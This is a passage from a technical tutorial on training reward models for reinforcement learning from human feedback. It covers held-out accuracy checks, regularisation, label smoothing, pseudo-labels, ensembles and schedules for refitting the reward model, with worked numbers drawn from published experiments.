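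A fixed recording also limits the damage from an inaccurate early reward model. The model can still misdirect the next batch of labels, but it can't lead the policy to generate worse data, as it can in an online run. The group's reward model is also deliberately pessimistic. It subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each predicted reward, which an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model doesn't do.

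### Setting the threshold by held-out accuracy

Since label counts don't transfer well between tasks, it seems better to use a count to decide when to check the reward model, and its accuracy to decide whether to start. The developer sets some comparisons aside, trains the reward model on the rest, and counts how often it prefers the same output as the labeler. With two options, guessing gives 50%. If the model gets a share $a$ of $n$ held-out comparisons right, the standard error is

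$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

Suppose the reward model gets 60% of held-out comparisons right. With 50 comparisons, the standard error is about 6.9 percentage points, so the range within two standard errors is 46% to 74%, and the model could easily be guessing. With 400 comparisons, the range narrows to 55–65%, which excludes the 50% expected from guessing.

The lower end of the range is above 50% when

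$$n > \frac{4a(1-a)}{(a-0.5)^2}.$$

| Observed accuracy | Held-out comparisons needed to exclude chance |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 400 |
| 60% | about 100 |
| 65% | about 40 |
| 70% | about 20 |

These numbers are bare minimums. A model with a true accuracy of 60% will score below 60% about half the time, so it would fail the check that often with only 100 held-out comparisons. With about 200, it would pass about four times in five.

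Repeated checks cause the opposite problem, because they give a bad reward model more chances to pass by luck. A reward model that is no better than chance has roughly a 2% probability of passing any one check. Over ten checks, each on fresh labels, the probability of at least one pass is about 20%. A developer who tests after every delivery of labels could require two passes in a row or use a stricter threshold.

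Beating chance is a low standard, but disagreement between labelers limits how high the required accuracy can be set. If a fraction $q$ of labelers prefer the more popular output in a pair, two of them agree with probability $0.5 + 2(q-0.5)^2$, while the best possible reward model matches a random labeler with probability $q$. The 73% agreement among OpenAI's labelers therefore implies a maximum accuracy of about 84%, assuming that they choose independently, so a run with similar agreement would never start if it required 90%.

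Performance on held-out labels may be a better guide to when to start policy training than the number of labels. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and training data. They measured that loss on 10,000 held-out comparisons, far more than a run has at the start. None of the experiments described here establishes an accuracy at which policy training becomes safe.

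### The cost of holding labels out

When labels are scarce, it is hard to spare any for testing. Ibarz and colleagues held out $1/e$ of their labels (about 37%) and used them to adjust the strength of regularisation. Of the first 500 labels, about 184 went into the test set and 316 into training. In the smallest schedule, the same rule left about 52 labels for training and 31 for testing. If a reward model scored 60% on 31 comparisons, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 78%, so the developer would give up more than a third of the labels and still not know whether the model had learned anything.

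Cross-validation makes better use of a small pool of labels. With 100 labels, the developer makes five groups of 20 and trains five temporary reward models, each on four of the groups. Each model is tested on the group it hasn't trained on. This uses all 100 labels for testing, so a measured accuracy of 60% has a range of about 50–70%, compared with 38–82% from a single group of 20. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the five models share most of their training labels. Afterwards, the developer can train a new reward model on all 100 labels. Cross-validation requires five extra training runs, but this is usually easier than collecting another 100 human judgments.

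Labels for the same prompt should all go in either the training set or the held-out set. If several labelers have answered the same query and their answers are divided between the two sets, the reward model can score well on the held-out set by memorising the query.

Checking the labelers uses up judgments too. Ziegler and colleagues found good workers by giving them test questions, whose answers they excluded from the experiments, and threw away the work of people who did badly. They note that in a short run, this checking can easily use more labels than training the reward model does.

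### What to do while waiting

The simplest option is to pause training while the first labels are collected. Ibarz and colleagues assumed a rate of 750 labels an hour for video clips, at which one person could supply 500 labels in 40 minutes and 5,000 in under seven hours. Text takes longer, but pausing still makes sense for many language tasks because a pretrained model already writes outputs worth comparing. A new robot policy moves more or less at random, so the reward model learns little from comparisons of its movements. For control tasks, it may therefore be better to improve the policy before asking for any labels.

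#### Training on demonstrations

In the Atari experiments, a policy first learned to imitate an expert player's demonstrations. It then played the game, and the annotator compared clips of its play. The reward model trained on these comparisons, and the policy then trained on the demonstrations again, this time with the learned rewards included.

The effect of demonstrations varied greatly between games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, policies made no progress from comparisons alone, because random play almost never scored points. In Q*bert, demonstrations plus the smallest label schedule beat the full schedule without demonstrations. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. They are also quick to record, with the five games of Montezuma's Revenge taking about 20 minutes at 15 steps a second. In Enduro, however, imitation held the policy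 back. The expert averaged only 641 points, while policies trained without demonstrations reached about 1,600.

Demonstrations can also provide labels directly. Ibarz and colleagues paired each of the 1,000 clips in the first 500 comparisons with a random demonstration clip and labeled the demonstration as better, which added 1,000 labels without any human work. The added labels helped in the three games that are hardest to explore but hurt in Breakout, where the expert had never used the high-scoring trick of tunnelling behind the wall.

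For language models, the equivalent is supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers, which Gao and colleagues applied to all their starting policies. Labelers don't always prefer the result. Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned one summarization policy on reference summaries before reinforcement learning and skipped this step for another. Labelers preferred the policy that skipped it 80% of the time on Reddit posts and 74% on news, although the fine-tuned policy scored higher on an automatic measure of overlap with the reference summaries. The policy without fine-tuning mostly copied whole sentences, which kept 55 of 60 sampled summaries accurate, compared with 31 of 60 for the fine-tuned policy.

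#### Exploring without a reward

A robot policy can also practise before anyone has defined the task. *PEBBLE* (2021) introduced a method that begins by rewarding the policy for reaching unfamiliar states. As Cheng and colleagues set it out, this exploration reward is

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert,$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest state among those the policy has already visited. The reward is larger when the nearest neighbours are far away, so the policy tries out many kinds of movement. People then compare clips that differ in visible ways, and according to *PEBBLE* their first labels are more informative than labels on randomly collected behaviour.

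The benefit can disappear when training switches to the learned reward. Cheng and colleagues observed a sharp drop in performance then, especially with noisy labels. The original method keeps the policy learned during exploration but resets the network that estimates future reward. That network then has to learn from an inaccurate new reward model, and its poor estimates erase much of what the policy gained from exploration.

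#### Pretraining the reward model

Cheng and colleagues made the switch more gradual by also training the reward model during exploration. They scaled the exploration rewards to lie between −1 and 1 and trained the model to predict them by minimising the squared error. When the first human labels arrive, the model's scores therefore still resemble the rewards the policy has been receiving.

The table shows average results over five runs, with a simulated annotator that gave the wrong answer in 10% or 30% of comparisons. The walking task had 500 or 1,000 labels in total, and the button-pressing task 10,000 or 20,000.

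| Task and error rate | No filter, no pretraining | No filter, pretraining | Filter, no pretraining | Filter and pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, 10% wrong (return) | 749 | 821 | 688 | 909 |
| Walking, 30% wrong (return) | 431 | 483 | 457 | 741 |
| Button pressing, 10% wrong (success) | 93% | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Button pressing, 30% wrong (success) | 22% | 26% | 65% | 80% |

Pretraining alone made only a small difference, well within the variation between runs. It helped much more when combined with the filter, which is based on how far each label departs from the reward model's prediction. Predictions from a reward model with random weights are not a useful comparison, particularly when labels are few. However, the pretrained reward model gives higher scores to novelty, so it still has to learn the task from the first human labels.

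Pretraining on general data helped the Atari reward models less. Ibarz and colleagues tried reusing layers from a network trained to classify small photographs, which slightly reduced the number of labels needed in a few games. They also tried learning from unlabeled game frames, but saw little improvement and less stable training. Reward models built from a language model start with much more relevant pretraining.

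Another way to use unlabeled behaviour is to give all of it a reward of zero. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier research in which this worked surprisingly well for offline control, even though some of the assigned rewards were wrong. The assumption of zero reward is most plausible in tasks such as mazes, where nearly every step earns no reward. For text, where most outputs have some merit, it would teach the reward model very little about which of two answers is better.

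## Fitting the reward model without memorising the labels

Once the pool holds enough labels, the developer fits the reward model, then refits it each time more labels arrive. Ziegler and colleagues trained a very large pretrained network for a single pass over the labels, while researchers working on Atari games trained tiny networks for hundreds or thousands of passes and relied on *regularisation*, meaning changes to training that discourage a model from fitting its data too closely. Neither approach was designed for a large language model with a few hundred labels, so we need to work out what each choice would do there.

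### Starting weights

Ziegler and colleagues trained one reward model before the policy's first episode and another 19 during the run. Each time, they started from the original language model with a new random final layer, instead of continuing from the previous reward model's weights, and made one pass through all the labels collected so far.

The table shows the difference for a pool that gains 100 labels a round for ten rounds. Each appearance of a label in a training batch counts as one use.

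| Training in each round | Total label uses | Passes through the first hundred labels behind the final weights | Passes through the tenth hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset, then one pass through the pool | 5,500 | 1 | 1 |
| Carry on, one pass through the pool | 5,500 | 10 | 1 |
| Carry on, 50 random batches of 16 | 8,000 | 23.4 | 0.8 |
| Carry on, one pass through the new labels only | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

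Resetting removes whatever the reward model memorised in the early rounds, but it can't undo what the policy already learned from those scores. The refits also take a manageable amount of compute. If the pool had grown to 60,000 labels in 20 equal steps, the refits would have used 630,000 labels in total, or about 2.5 million texts at four per query. By comparison, the policy trained on 2 million texts four times each, or 8 million in total.

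Replacing the final layer at each fit makes the scores less consistent from one fit to the next. Each new layer gives them a new arbitrary offset and scale. Rescaling them to mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's outputs corrects this, but individual outputs can still receive different scores. One fit might score summary A at 1.2 and summary B at 0.4, while the next scores them at 0.7 and 0.9, because the random weights and the order of the labels were different. The policy's target then changes even if none of the new labels relate to those summaries. Continuing from the old weights makes the scores change more gradually, but it also preserves old errors.

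Resetting has another weakness when the pool is very small. At the batch size of 8 that Ziegler and colleagues used for style tasks, one pass over 100 labels takes only 13 training steps, compared with 625 for 5,000 labels. After 13 steps at a low learning rate, the scores may still depend mostly on the random final layer. Such a model has learned little, even though it hasn't memorised the labels, and rescaling its scores to variance 1 lets this random variation influence the policy as much as a real preference would. A single pass is therefore safer with thousands of labels than with a hundred. With a very small pool, the developer should use cross-validation to compare several numbers of passes, starting each run from fresh weights.

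The reward model can also start from the current policy, which has already adapted to the task. In their Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues found that copying weights from the policy to the reward model, or sharing weights between them, destabilised training. Ziegler and colleagues always restarted the reward model from the original language model. Neither group reports a controlled comparison of resetting the reward model with continuing to train it, so the case for resetting depends mainly on the arithmetic above and on the evidence that repeated passes cause overfitting.

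### Replaying old labels

Training only on the newest labels takes little compute and uses each label once, but the reward model may forget the earlier ones. This matters because the policy keeps some of its old behaviour. The KL penalty holds it near the reference model, and it may return to earlier kinds of output if the reward changes. A batch of 100 new labels is also a noisy sample, so a reward model trained only on that batch will partly fit the noise.

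Training on the whole pool has the opposite problem. When 100 new labels join 900 old ones, a random batch of 16 contains an average of 1.6 new labels, so each new label gets 0.8 passes over 50 batches. If the developer fills half of every batch with new labels, each new label gets 4 passes and each old one 0.44. The model then adapts faster, but the risk of memorising a small set returns. Using a smaller share of new labels or fewer batches would lower that risk.

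Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari reward model by looping continuously over a moving window of the most recent 3,000 labels, so that new labels would keep enough weight once the total became large. The window drops nothing until a run has collected more than 3,000 labels, so it doesn't help at the start. Ibarz and colleagues sampled uniformly from everything they had collected, up to 6,800 labels. Both approaches worked, but neither paper compares them.

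Replay also leaves a gap if every comparison is between two outputs of the same policy, because no label then directly compares early outputs with late ones. Ziegler and colleagues partly filled this gap when they measured progress by asking labelers to choose among two outputs from the original model and two from the current policy. These answers could join the training set afterwards. Including a few such mixed comparisons in each batch would train the reward model to rank the new behaviour against the old.

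### Regularisation in the control and Atari experiments

The Atari reward models reused their labels far more often than language experiments suggest is safe. Christiano and colleagues trained on about one label for every 10 steps of play, which over 50 million steps comes to 5 million uses of 5,500 labels, or roughly 900 each. Ibarz and colleagues trained their reward model on 50,000 batches of 16 labels before the policy's main training began, then on 6,250 more batches after each of 500 rounds. By the end, it had used each label more than 7,000 times on average.

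These networks were very small. The layer sizes in the two papers imply about 65,000 parameters, or about 10 per label with the full set of 6,800, whereas Ziegler and colleagues' model had about 12,900 per label. The networks also started from random weights, so they needed many passes to learn even the game's basic visual features. Most of the labels came from a simulated annotator that made no mistakes. The number of passes doesn't carry over to language models, but the methods that kept the networks usable may still help.

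#### Held-out labels and an adjustable penalty

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and averaged their scores. For a pool of $n$ labels, each model trained on $n$ draws made at random with replacement, so some labels appeared several times and others not at all. The chance that a given label is never drawn is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^n \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 37\%.$$

They held out the same share of labels to validate each model, presumably because a model could be tested on the labels it was not trained on. These labels differ across the three models, so only about 5% of the pool ($1/e^3$) goes unused in training all three. Ibarz and colleagues trained a single model, so they used their held-out labels only to set the strength of regularisation.

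An *L2 penalty* adds $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ to the loss, where $w$ is the network's weights and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. As the reward gap for a single comparison widens, the penalty eventually rises by more than the rest of the loss falls. If the gap equals a single weight, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 2.8 for $\lambda = 0.01$ and 1.2 for $\lambda = 0.1$.

Nobody knows the right $\lambda$ in advance, so the software adjusts it during training to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. It strengthens the penalty when the ratio rises above 1.5, which is a sign of memorisation, and relaxes it when the ratio falls below 1.1, which suggests that the model could safely fit more closely. Ibarz and colleagues started at $\lambda = 0.0001$ and changed it by 0.1% per training step. At that rate $\lambda$ takes about 700 steps to double, so it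 can double nine times in one round of 6,250 batches.

The method depends on a reliable validation loss, which a small pool can't provide. With 31 held-out labels, a few atypical ones can push the ratio out of range and change the penalty in the wrong direction. Ties can also hide overfitting. Suppose half the labels in both sets are ties, which the model predicts perfectly, at a loss of 0.69 each. If the other labels have a loss of 0.10 in training and 0.45 in validation, the overall ratio is only 1.44. The software would leave the penalty unchanged, although the ratio is 4.5 on the labels that express a preference. When there are many ties, it would be better to calculate the ratio on those labels only.

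#### An allowance for random answers

Both groups also assumed that the annotator answers at random 10% of the time. If the reward model's ordinary prediction is $P$, training uses

$$P_e = 0.9P + 0.05,$$

which always lies between 0.05 and 0.95. The reasoning is that people make some slips however obvious the right answer is, whereas the Bradley-Terry model treats a mistake as almost impossible when the gap is large.

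The change mainly affects labels that strongly contradict the model. Suppose the model scores output A six points above output B, and the annotator chooses B. Under the ordinary loss, this label has a gradient of 0.998, close to the maximum of 1. The adjusted loss treats the label as a probable mistake and reduces the gradient to 0.04, so the label has little effect on training. When the scores are equal, the gradients are 0.50 under the ordinary loss and 0.45 under the adjusted loss, so a wrong label that arrives before the model has learned anything does almost as much damage with the adjustment as without it.

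The allowance doesn't limit the scores either. If an output has won its only comparison, the adjusted loss still falls as the gap between the two outputs' scores widens, so the best-fitting gap is still infinite.

If 10% of answers are random, about 5% of all answers will be wrong, because half of the random choices between two clips will be right. Ibarz and colleagues observed error rates of 5% to 10% among their human annotators. Labelers disagree much more about text, but many of those disagreements concern outputs of similar quality, and the Bradley-Terry model already allows for disagreement in such cases.

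#### Noise and a penalty on the scores

Ibarz and colleagues added several more safeguards. They blurred the memorable details of each image with random noise of amplitude 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so no two passes showed the network exactly the same picture. They also penalised the square of each predicted reward, which keeps scores near zero unless the labels give good reason to move them. *Dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network at each step, made it harder for the model to rely on any one feature. (Ziegler and colleagues turned dropout off for their single pass.)

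The resulting reward models didn't fit many of their training labels, but this wasn't always a disadvantage. In Enduro, a driving game, the training loss ended at more than four times its theoretical minimum. The simulated annotator preferred one clip to another even when their scores differed by a single point, and the network never learned these distinctions. It learned the important events, such as crashes, and the policy still outscored the human expert.

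It is hard to tell which safeguards mattered most. Christiano and colleagues say their changes helped in early experiments. They tested the method without the L2 penalty, but drew no conclusion about the penalty when discussing the results. When they replaced the three models with one, they also stopped choosing queries by disagreement, so that test doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

### Iterative Data Smoothing

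Zhu and colleagues' *Iterative Data Smoothing* algorithm changes the labels, whereas the penalties above restrain the model. Each comparison's label $y$ starts at 1 if the first output won and 0 if it lost. The algorithm then repeats two steps.

1. Train the reward model on the current labels, using the cross-entropy loss.
2. Move each label part of the way towards the model's new prediction $P$:

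$$y \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,y + \beta P.$$

The labels become *soft*, meaning they can take any value between 0 and 1. If the model has learned a preference well, its prediction stays close to the labels, so they change little on average. If it has hardly learned the preference, its prediction is still near 0.5, and the label moves towards 0.5 too.

In the earlier example, output A won 60 of its 100 comparisons and output B won its only comparison. Suppose output C was the opponent in every comparison. C's score stays fixed at zero, and A and B also start at zero. Each step adds to the score of A or B 0.04 times the sum of $y - P$ over that output's comparisons, with $\beta = 0.7$.

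The first step gives the same scores as the single gradient step described earlier, 0.40 for A and 0.02 for B. The model now predicts that A beats C with probability 0.599 and B beats C with probability 0.505. The labels for A's wins fall from 1 to $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.599 = 0.72$, and the labels for its losses rise from 0 to 0.42. B's only label falls from 1 to 0.65.

In the second step, A's labels average 0.599, which already matches the prediction, so its score barely moves and ends at 0.402. B's score rises by $0.04 \times (0.65 - 0.505) \approx 0.006$, to 0.026, and its label falls to 0.55. If the process continues, A stays at about 0.40 and B levels off at about 0.03 instead of rising without limit.

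The result depends on the two step sizes. If the scores moved a tenth as fast with the same $\beta$, the labels would soften before the model had learned from them, and A would stop at about 0.05. Zhu and colleagues state more generally that the label updates must be slow compared with the score updates for well-covered pairs, but fast compared with those for rare pairs.

They also prove that if their simplified equations run to convergence, all scores become equal, so the method gives good scores only before then. Those equations use one shared soft label for each pair of options. With a separate label for every comparison, as in the steps above, training converges once the labels match the predictions, which may happen while the gap between the two options' scores is still much too small.

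#### Experiments with the algorithm

The first test used 60 simulated comparisons among 10 or 20 options, most of them on one pair. Training with the ordinary loss led to overfitting, while under Iterative Data Smoothing the loss on new comparisons kept falling until training converged. The policy built from the smoothed scores also reached the best possible reward. Zhu and colleagues ran this test with only one random seed, so it illustrates the mechanism more than it measures the average benefit.

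The language experiments used three reward models that began to overfit after one or two epochs with the ordinary loss. With Iterative Data Smoothing at $\beta = 0.7$, the held-out loss of all three kept falling beyond that point. For each method, a policy was then trained on scores from the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The ordinary reward model led to overoptimisation within a few thousand steps, whereas the true reward kept growing with the smoothed one.

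These experiments support the method, but they relied on a large validation set, which a new run lacks. Zhu and colleagues deliberately made the set large so that they could restore the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch, because a bad set of updated labels could harm the model. At $\beta = 0.7$, one update turns a label against the human's choice whenever the model gives that choice less than about a 29% chance. This can correct a labeler's mistake, but an inaccurate early model could also overturn good labels.

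In the language experiments, Iterative Data Smoothing first changes the labels after a full epoch, so it has no effect if a developer resets the model and makes one pass at each refit. It is useful only for longer training.

Zhu and colleagues also tried keeping the original labels and giving less weight to those the model was unsure about. This version has better theoretical properties because training can end at the true scores, but in preliminary experiments it performed worse and still overfitted.

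#### Ordinary label smoothing

Label smoothing is a simpler method, in which the developer replaces every 1 with a fixed number such as 0.9 and every 0 with 0.1, then trains as usual. The reward gap that minimises the loss on a single comparison becomes $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ instead of infinity, and the method works from the first pass. However, it smooths every label by the same amount, whether 99 similar comparisons support it or none.

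The table applies the remedies to the same two outputs, still holding C at zero and letting the scores of A and B move independently. Training continues until the scores settle, except in the case of the single gradient step.

| Remedy | A's score (60 wins in 100) | B's score (1 win in 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | No limit |
| One gradient step | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Allowance for 10% random answers | 0.45 | No limit |
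| Label smoothing at 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.32 | 2.20 |
| Penalty of 0.1 × score² | 0.40 | 1.18 |
| Penalty of 1 × score² | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Iterative Data Smoothing | 0.40 | 0.03 |

Only three of the remedies put A ahead of B. Label smoothing makes B's score finite but leaves it nearly seven times as high as A's. A penalty on the scores takes the amount of evidence into account, because A's 100 comparisons can outweigh it and B's single comparison can't. The penalty must be strong enough, though. In a real network the scores of similar outputs move together, so the differences would be less extreme. Zhu and colleagues didn't compare their method with label smoothing, so it isn't known whether their method works better in practice.

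People can also supply soft labels directly. Christiano and colleagues recorded a tie as 0.5 for each clip, which pulls the gap between the clips' predicted rewards towards zero. If three of five labelers choose the same output, a label of 0.6 describes their answers better than a majority vote. Unlike a smoothed label, it adds information about how close the choice was.

### Pseudo-labels

The policy can easily generate as many pairs of outputs as the developer wants. A *pseudo-label* is the reward model's own prediction for such a pair, which the developer treats as if it were a human label.

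In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) first trained a model on human labels. They then used it to predict the better response in each unlabelled pair and kept only the predictions with at least 80% confidence. They trained the model further on the human labels and the kept predictions together, then repeated the process with fresh predictions. Selecting the confident predictions is essential, because training on every prediction would only teach the model what it already predicts.

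The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response.

| Model | Human labels used | After human labels | After three rounds of pseudo-labels | With human labels for all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 175,000 | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 43,750 | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |

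Pseudo-labels therefore closed about 76% of the gap to full labelling for Gemma and 88% for Llama 3, with most of the improvement coming in the first two rounds. He and colleagues also used each version of the Gemma reward model to choose between responses, then trained a language model directly on these choices. The language model scored 1.41 on a ten-point conversation test before training, 1.76 after training with the original reward model, and 2.29 after training with the improved one.

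*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) started with 15% of the human labels in each of four datasets. Its reward model estimates the probability that each answer is good. At first, the method kept pairs in which one answer scored above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. Once too few pairs met this test, it kept those whose scores differed by at least 0.3, and it stopped when too few pairs met the second test as well. On one dataset, the minimum was 600 predictions.

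They then retrained the model with a loss that falls to zero once the preferred answer outscores the other by a chosen margin, so the pair no longer pushes their scores apart. Performance improved by an average of 7.88% over the starting models and sometimes exceeded that of models trained on all the human labels.

#### When a model confirms its own errors

A confidence threshold works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Overfitting inflates confidence, so the model that has memorised the most would produce the most pseudo-labels. The model in the earlier example ranks 70% of new pairs correctly. With score gaps of 1, its confidence is 73%, so no pair passes an 80% threshold. With gaps of 5, its confidence is over 99% and every pair passes, although 30% of the pseudo-labels are wrong.

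He and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on few labels may produce bad pseudo-labels and spread its errors through training, though they expect the threshold to reduce this problem substantially. Their Gemma model was underconfident at first and became better calibrated over three rounds, but it started with 175,000 human labels. Even the smaller set of 43,750 is hundreds of times the size of a pool of 100.

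A reward model's average accuracy can also rise while its accuracy on part of the task falls. The group's smallest model, PairRM, had already learned from other preference data, so they trained it only on pseudo-labels. Its average accuracy rose from 58% to 70%, mostly because of a large improvement on safety questions. Its accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 53% to 43%, which is worse than guessing.

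The two methods also differ in how long a wrong pseudo-label lasts. He and colleagues rebuild the training set from the human labels in every round, so an error disappears if the model becomes less confident about it. Huang and colleagues add new pairs to those from earlier rounds, so early errors can harm training for longer.

Neither experiment used pairs from a policy that was training on the reward model at the same time. Such training pushes the policy toward outputs that the reward model rates highly, including those it rates too highly. The reward model may be very confident about these outputs, and pseudo-labels would then reinforce the errors that the policy is exploiting.

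With only a few hundred labels, pseudo-labels are therefore hard to recommend unless people check them. The developer could ask labelers to judge 50 of the pairs that passed the threshold, without showing them the predictions. If the labelers agreed with only 30 of the 50 predictions (60%), an 80% threshold would clearly be misleading. The developer can also add the labelers' answers to the pool as ordinary labels.

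### Averaging several reward models

Training several reward models and averaging their scores reduces the errors that differ between them, such as those caused by random starting weights or the order of the labels. If each model's errors have variance $v$, and the correlation between any two models' errors is $c$, the average of $k$ models has an error variance of

$$v\left(c + \frac{1-c}{k}\right).$$

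Averaging three models cuts the variance by a third if their correlation is 0.5, but by only 7% if it is 0.9. At a correlation of 0.9, the reduction can't exceed 10%, however many models are averaged.

Reward models that share a pretrained network and a small pool of labels are likely to make many of the same mistakes. Training each model on a different random sample of the labels helps only a little, because with three models, a given wrong label still ends up in the training data of at least two about 69% of the time. Averaging the models' scores also can't supply information about kinds of output that nobody has labelled.

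Christiano and colleagues rescaled each model's scores before averaging, because otherwise the model with the largest scores would dominate. This is a particular risk with few labels, since the most overfitted model may also have the widest gaps between scores. The main drawback of averaging is the extra computation, because every model must score every output. Ibarz and colleagues went back to a single model after finding that the ensemble slowed reward model updates and did not improve their choice of clips to label. Averaging makes more sense when a developer resets the reward model at each refit, because it also reduces random changes in scores between fits.

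### Freezing the pretrained layers

The developer can also leave the pretrained layers unchanged and train only the final layer. In Ziegler and colleagues' model, this would reduce the number of trainable weights from 774 million to about 1,280. The features that describe each output would stay fixed, so training could no longer change them to distinguish individual examples.

The final layer can still memorise a small pool on its own, so it needs an L2 penalty too. With the pretrained layers frozen and the penalty in place, the fit has only one best solution, which doesn't depend on the starting weights or the order of the labels. If training runs to completion, it therefore doesn't matter whether the developer resets the weights or continues from the previous ones, and scores change only when the labels or the penalty change. Fitting is also very quick once the software has stored the features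 for each output, so the developer can test many penalty strengths by cross-validation.

Training only the final layer limits the reward model to combining features that the frozen network already represents. These may be enough for a task such as recognising cheerful fiction. Ziegler and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models can learn to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples, and suggest this is one reason their style tasks needed so little data. Judging whether a summary is accurate may depend on details that the frozen features don't capture well, in which case more labels would help little. One sign of this is that held-out accuracy stops rising as labels are added. The developer can then train the upper layers as well, and keep the change only if the model predicts held-out labels better.

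## Setting the update schedule and its label-count gates

Two kinds of rule control when to refit the reward model. A *trigger* starts a refit when a condition holds, such as the arrival of 100 new labels. A *label-count gate* makes the policy wait until people have supplied a set number of labels. A run can have either rule without the other, and the difference matters most when annotators fall behind.

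### Four triggers for a refit

A developer can refit the reward model after a set number of policy steps, after a set number of new labels, when the label pool has grown by a fixed proportion, or when accuracy on held-out labels drops. The table compares these rules for a pool of 2,000 labels, with 100 more planned every 10,000 episodes. In the last column, the annotators work at a quarter of the planned speed while the policy keeps training.

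| Trigger | Labels on schedule | Labels at a quarter of the planned speed |
|---|---|---|
| Every 10,000 episodes | Each refit adds 100 new labels | Each refit adds 25 new labels |
| Every 100 new labels | A refit every 10,000 episodes | A refit every 40,000 episodes |
| Every 10% of growth in the pool | A refit every 20,000 episodes | A refit every 80,000 episodes |
| A drop in accuracy, checked on every 100 new labels | A check every 10,000 episodes | A check every 40,000 episodes |

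Scheduling refits by policy steps makes computing easy to plan, but the refits continue even if no labels arrive. A reward model that keeps its weights between refits then makes more and more passes over the same labels. Scheduling refits by label count avoids this because each refit waits for a fixed number of new labels. However, the policy trains for longer on each version of the reward model, and if labeling stops, the reward model stops changing.

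A growth rule suits large pools, where 100 more labels hardly change the fit, but it refits too often when the pool is small. Starting from 100 labels, a 10% rule triggers 24 refits by the time the pool reaches 1,000, the first after only 10 new labels. Refitting every 100 labels triggers 9. The developer can avoid the extra refits by setting a minimum, such as 10% growth or 100 new labels, whichever is larger.

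An accuracy trigger tests what the developer cares about, whether the reward model still predicts people's choices between current outputs, but it needs fresh labels. With 100 labels, the standard error of the accuracy estimate is nearly 5 percentage points, so a real fall from 70% to 60% is only about two standard errors. When annotators are slow, the policy can change a lot before there are enough labels to detect a fall in accuracy. Accuracy can also fall because the policy's outputs have become more alike and harder to rank, and refitting the reward model may not restore it in that case.

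### A gate tied to the policy's progress

All four triggers leave the policy free to run ahead of the labels. Ziegler and colleagues prevented this in their online experiments with a gate that rises as training proceeds. Before episode $n$, the policy pauses if the run has fewer than $l(n)$ labels, where

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{T}\right)^2\right).$$

Here $n$ is the index of the next episode, $T$ is the number of episodes in the run (2 million in the paper's experiments), $N_0$ is the number of labels required before the first episode, and $N$ is the number of labels planned for the whole run. Setting $N = N_0$ makes the gate constant and gives offline collection.

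In the formula, $1 - n/T$ is the fraction of the run remaining, and its square is the fraction of the later labels still to come. Halfway through the run, a quarter of the later labels remain. For example, if $N_0$ = 10,000 and $N$ = 60,000, the gate is 31,875 labels after 0.5 million episodes, 47,500 after 1 million and 56,875 after 1.5 million.

The number of new labels required per episode is the slope of the formula,

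$$\frac{2(N-N_0)}{T}\left(1-\frac{n}{T}\right).$$

In the example, the rate is one label per 20 episodes at the start, one per 40 at the halfway point and one per 80 at 1.5 million episodes. With the group's batch size of 512 for summaries, the first batches each require about 26 new labels.

A second rule kept the labelers supplied. Whenever the total number of requests was less than $l(n) + 1{,}000$, the software sent another batch to the labeling company. This meant that people still had at least 1,000 queries to answer when the labels had only just kept up with the gate. (Without such a buffer, the labelers may end up waiting for the policy. The instructions that Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors warn that the server occasionally runs out of clips, and advise waiting a minute and refreshing the page.)

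Because of the buffer, labels are slightly old by the time they count towards the gate. In the example, a query sent at the start counts about 20,000 episodes later, and one sent at the halfway point about 41,000 episodes later. The request rule also limits how far labeling can get ahead of the policy's training. If fast labelers could finish all 60,000 queries in the first week, none of their answers would cover the outputs the policy produced afterwards.

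#### Even in labels, uneven in episodes

Ziegler and colleagues spaced their 19 refits evenly in $l(n)$. If the refits divide the 50,000 later labels into 20 equal intervals, there is one every 2,500 labels. Refit number $k$ comes before episode

$$n_k = T\left(1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{k}{20}}\right).$$

| Refit | Labels in the pool | Episodes completed | Episodes since the previous fit |
|---|---|---|---|
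| Initial fit | 10,000 | 0 | – |
| 1st | 12,500 | 51,000 | 51,000 |
| 5th | 22,500 | 268,000 | 57,000 |
| 10th | 35,000 | 586,000 | 69,000 |
| 15th | 47,500 | 1,000,000 | 95,000 |
| 19th | 57,500 | 1,553,000 | 185,000 |
| End of run | 60,000 | 2,000,000 | 447,000 |

The policy therefore trains for about 51,000 episodes before the first refit and 185,000 between the last two. It then trains against one fixed reward model for the last 447,000 episodes, or 22% of the run. The final 2,500 labels arrive too late for any refit, so they are useful only for evaluating the policy or starting another run.

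The gate guarantees that labels exist, but they don't affect the policy until the next refit. Because the intervals at the end are long, the policy can spend the last part of the run exploiting an error that the newest labels would have corrected, even if every label arrives on time.

Refitting whenever the pool had grown by 25% would stretch the intervals further. Under the same gate, it would take 8 refits instead of 19. The first would still come after 51,000 episodes, but the last two would be about 815,000 episodes apart.

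### Falling label rates in games and simulated control

The Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues used elapsed steps as the trigger. Their protocol ran as follows.

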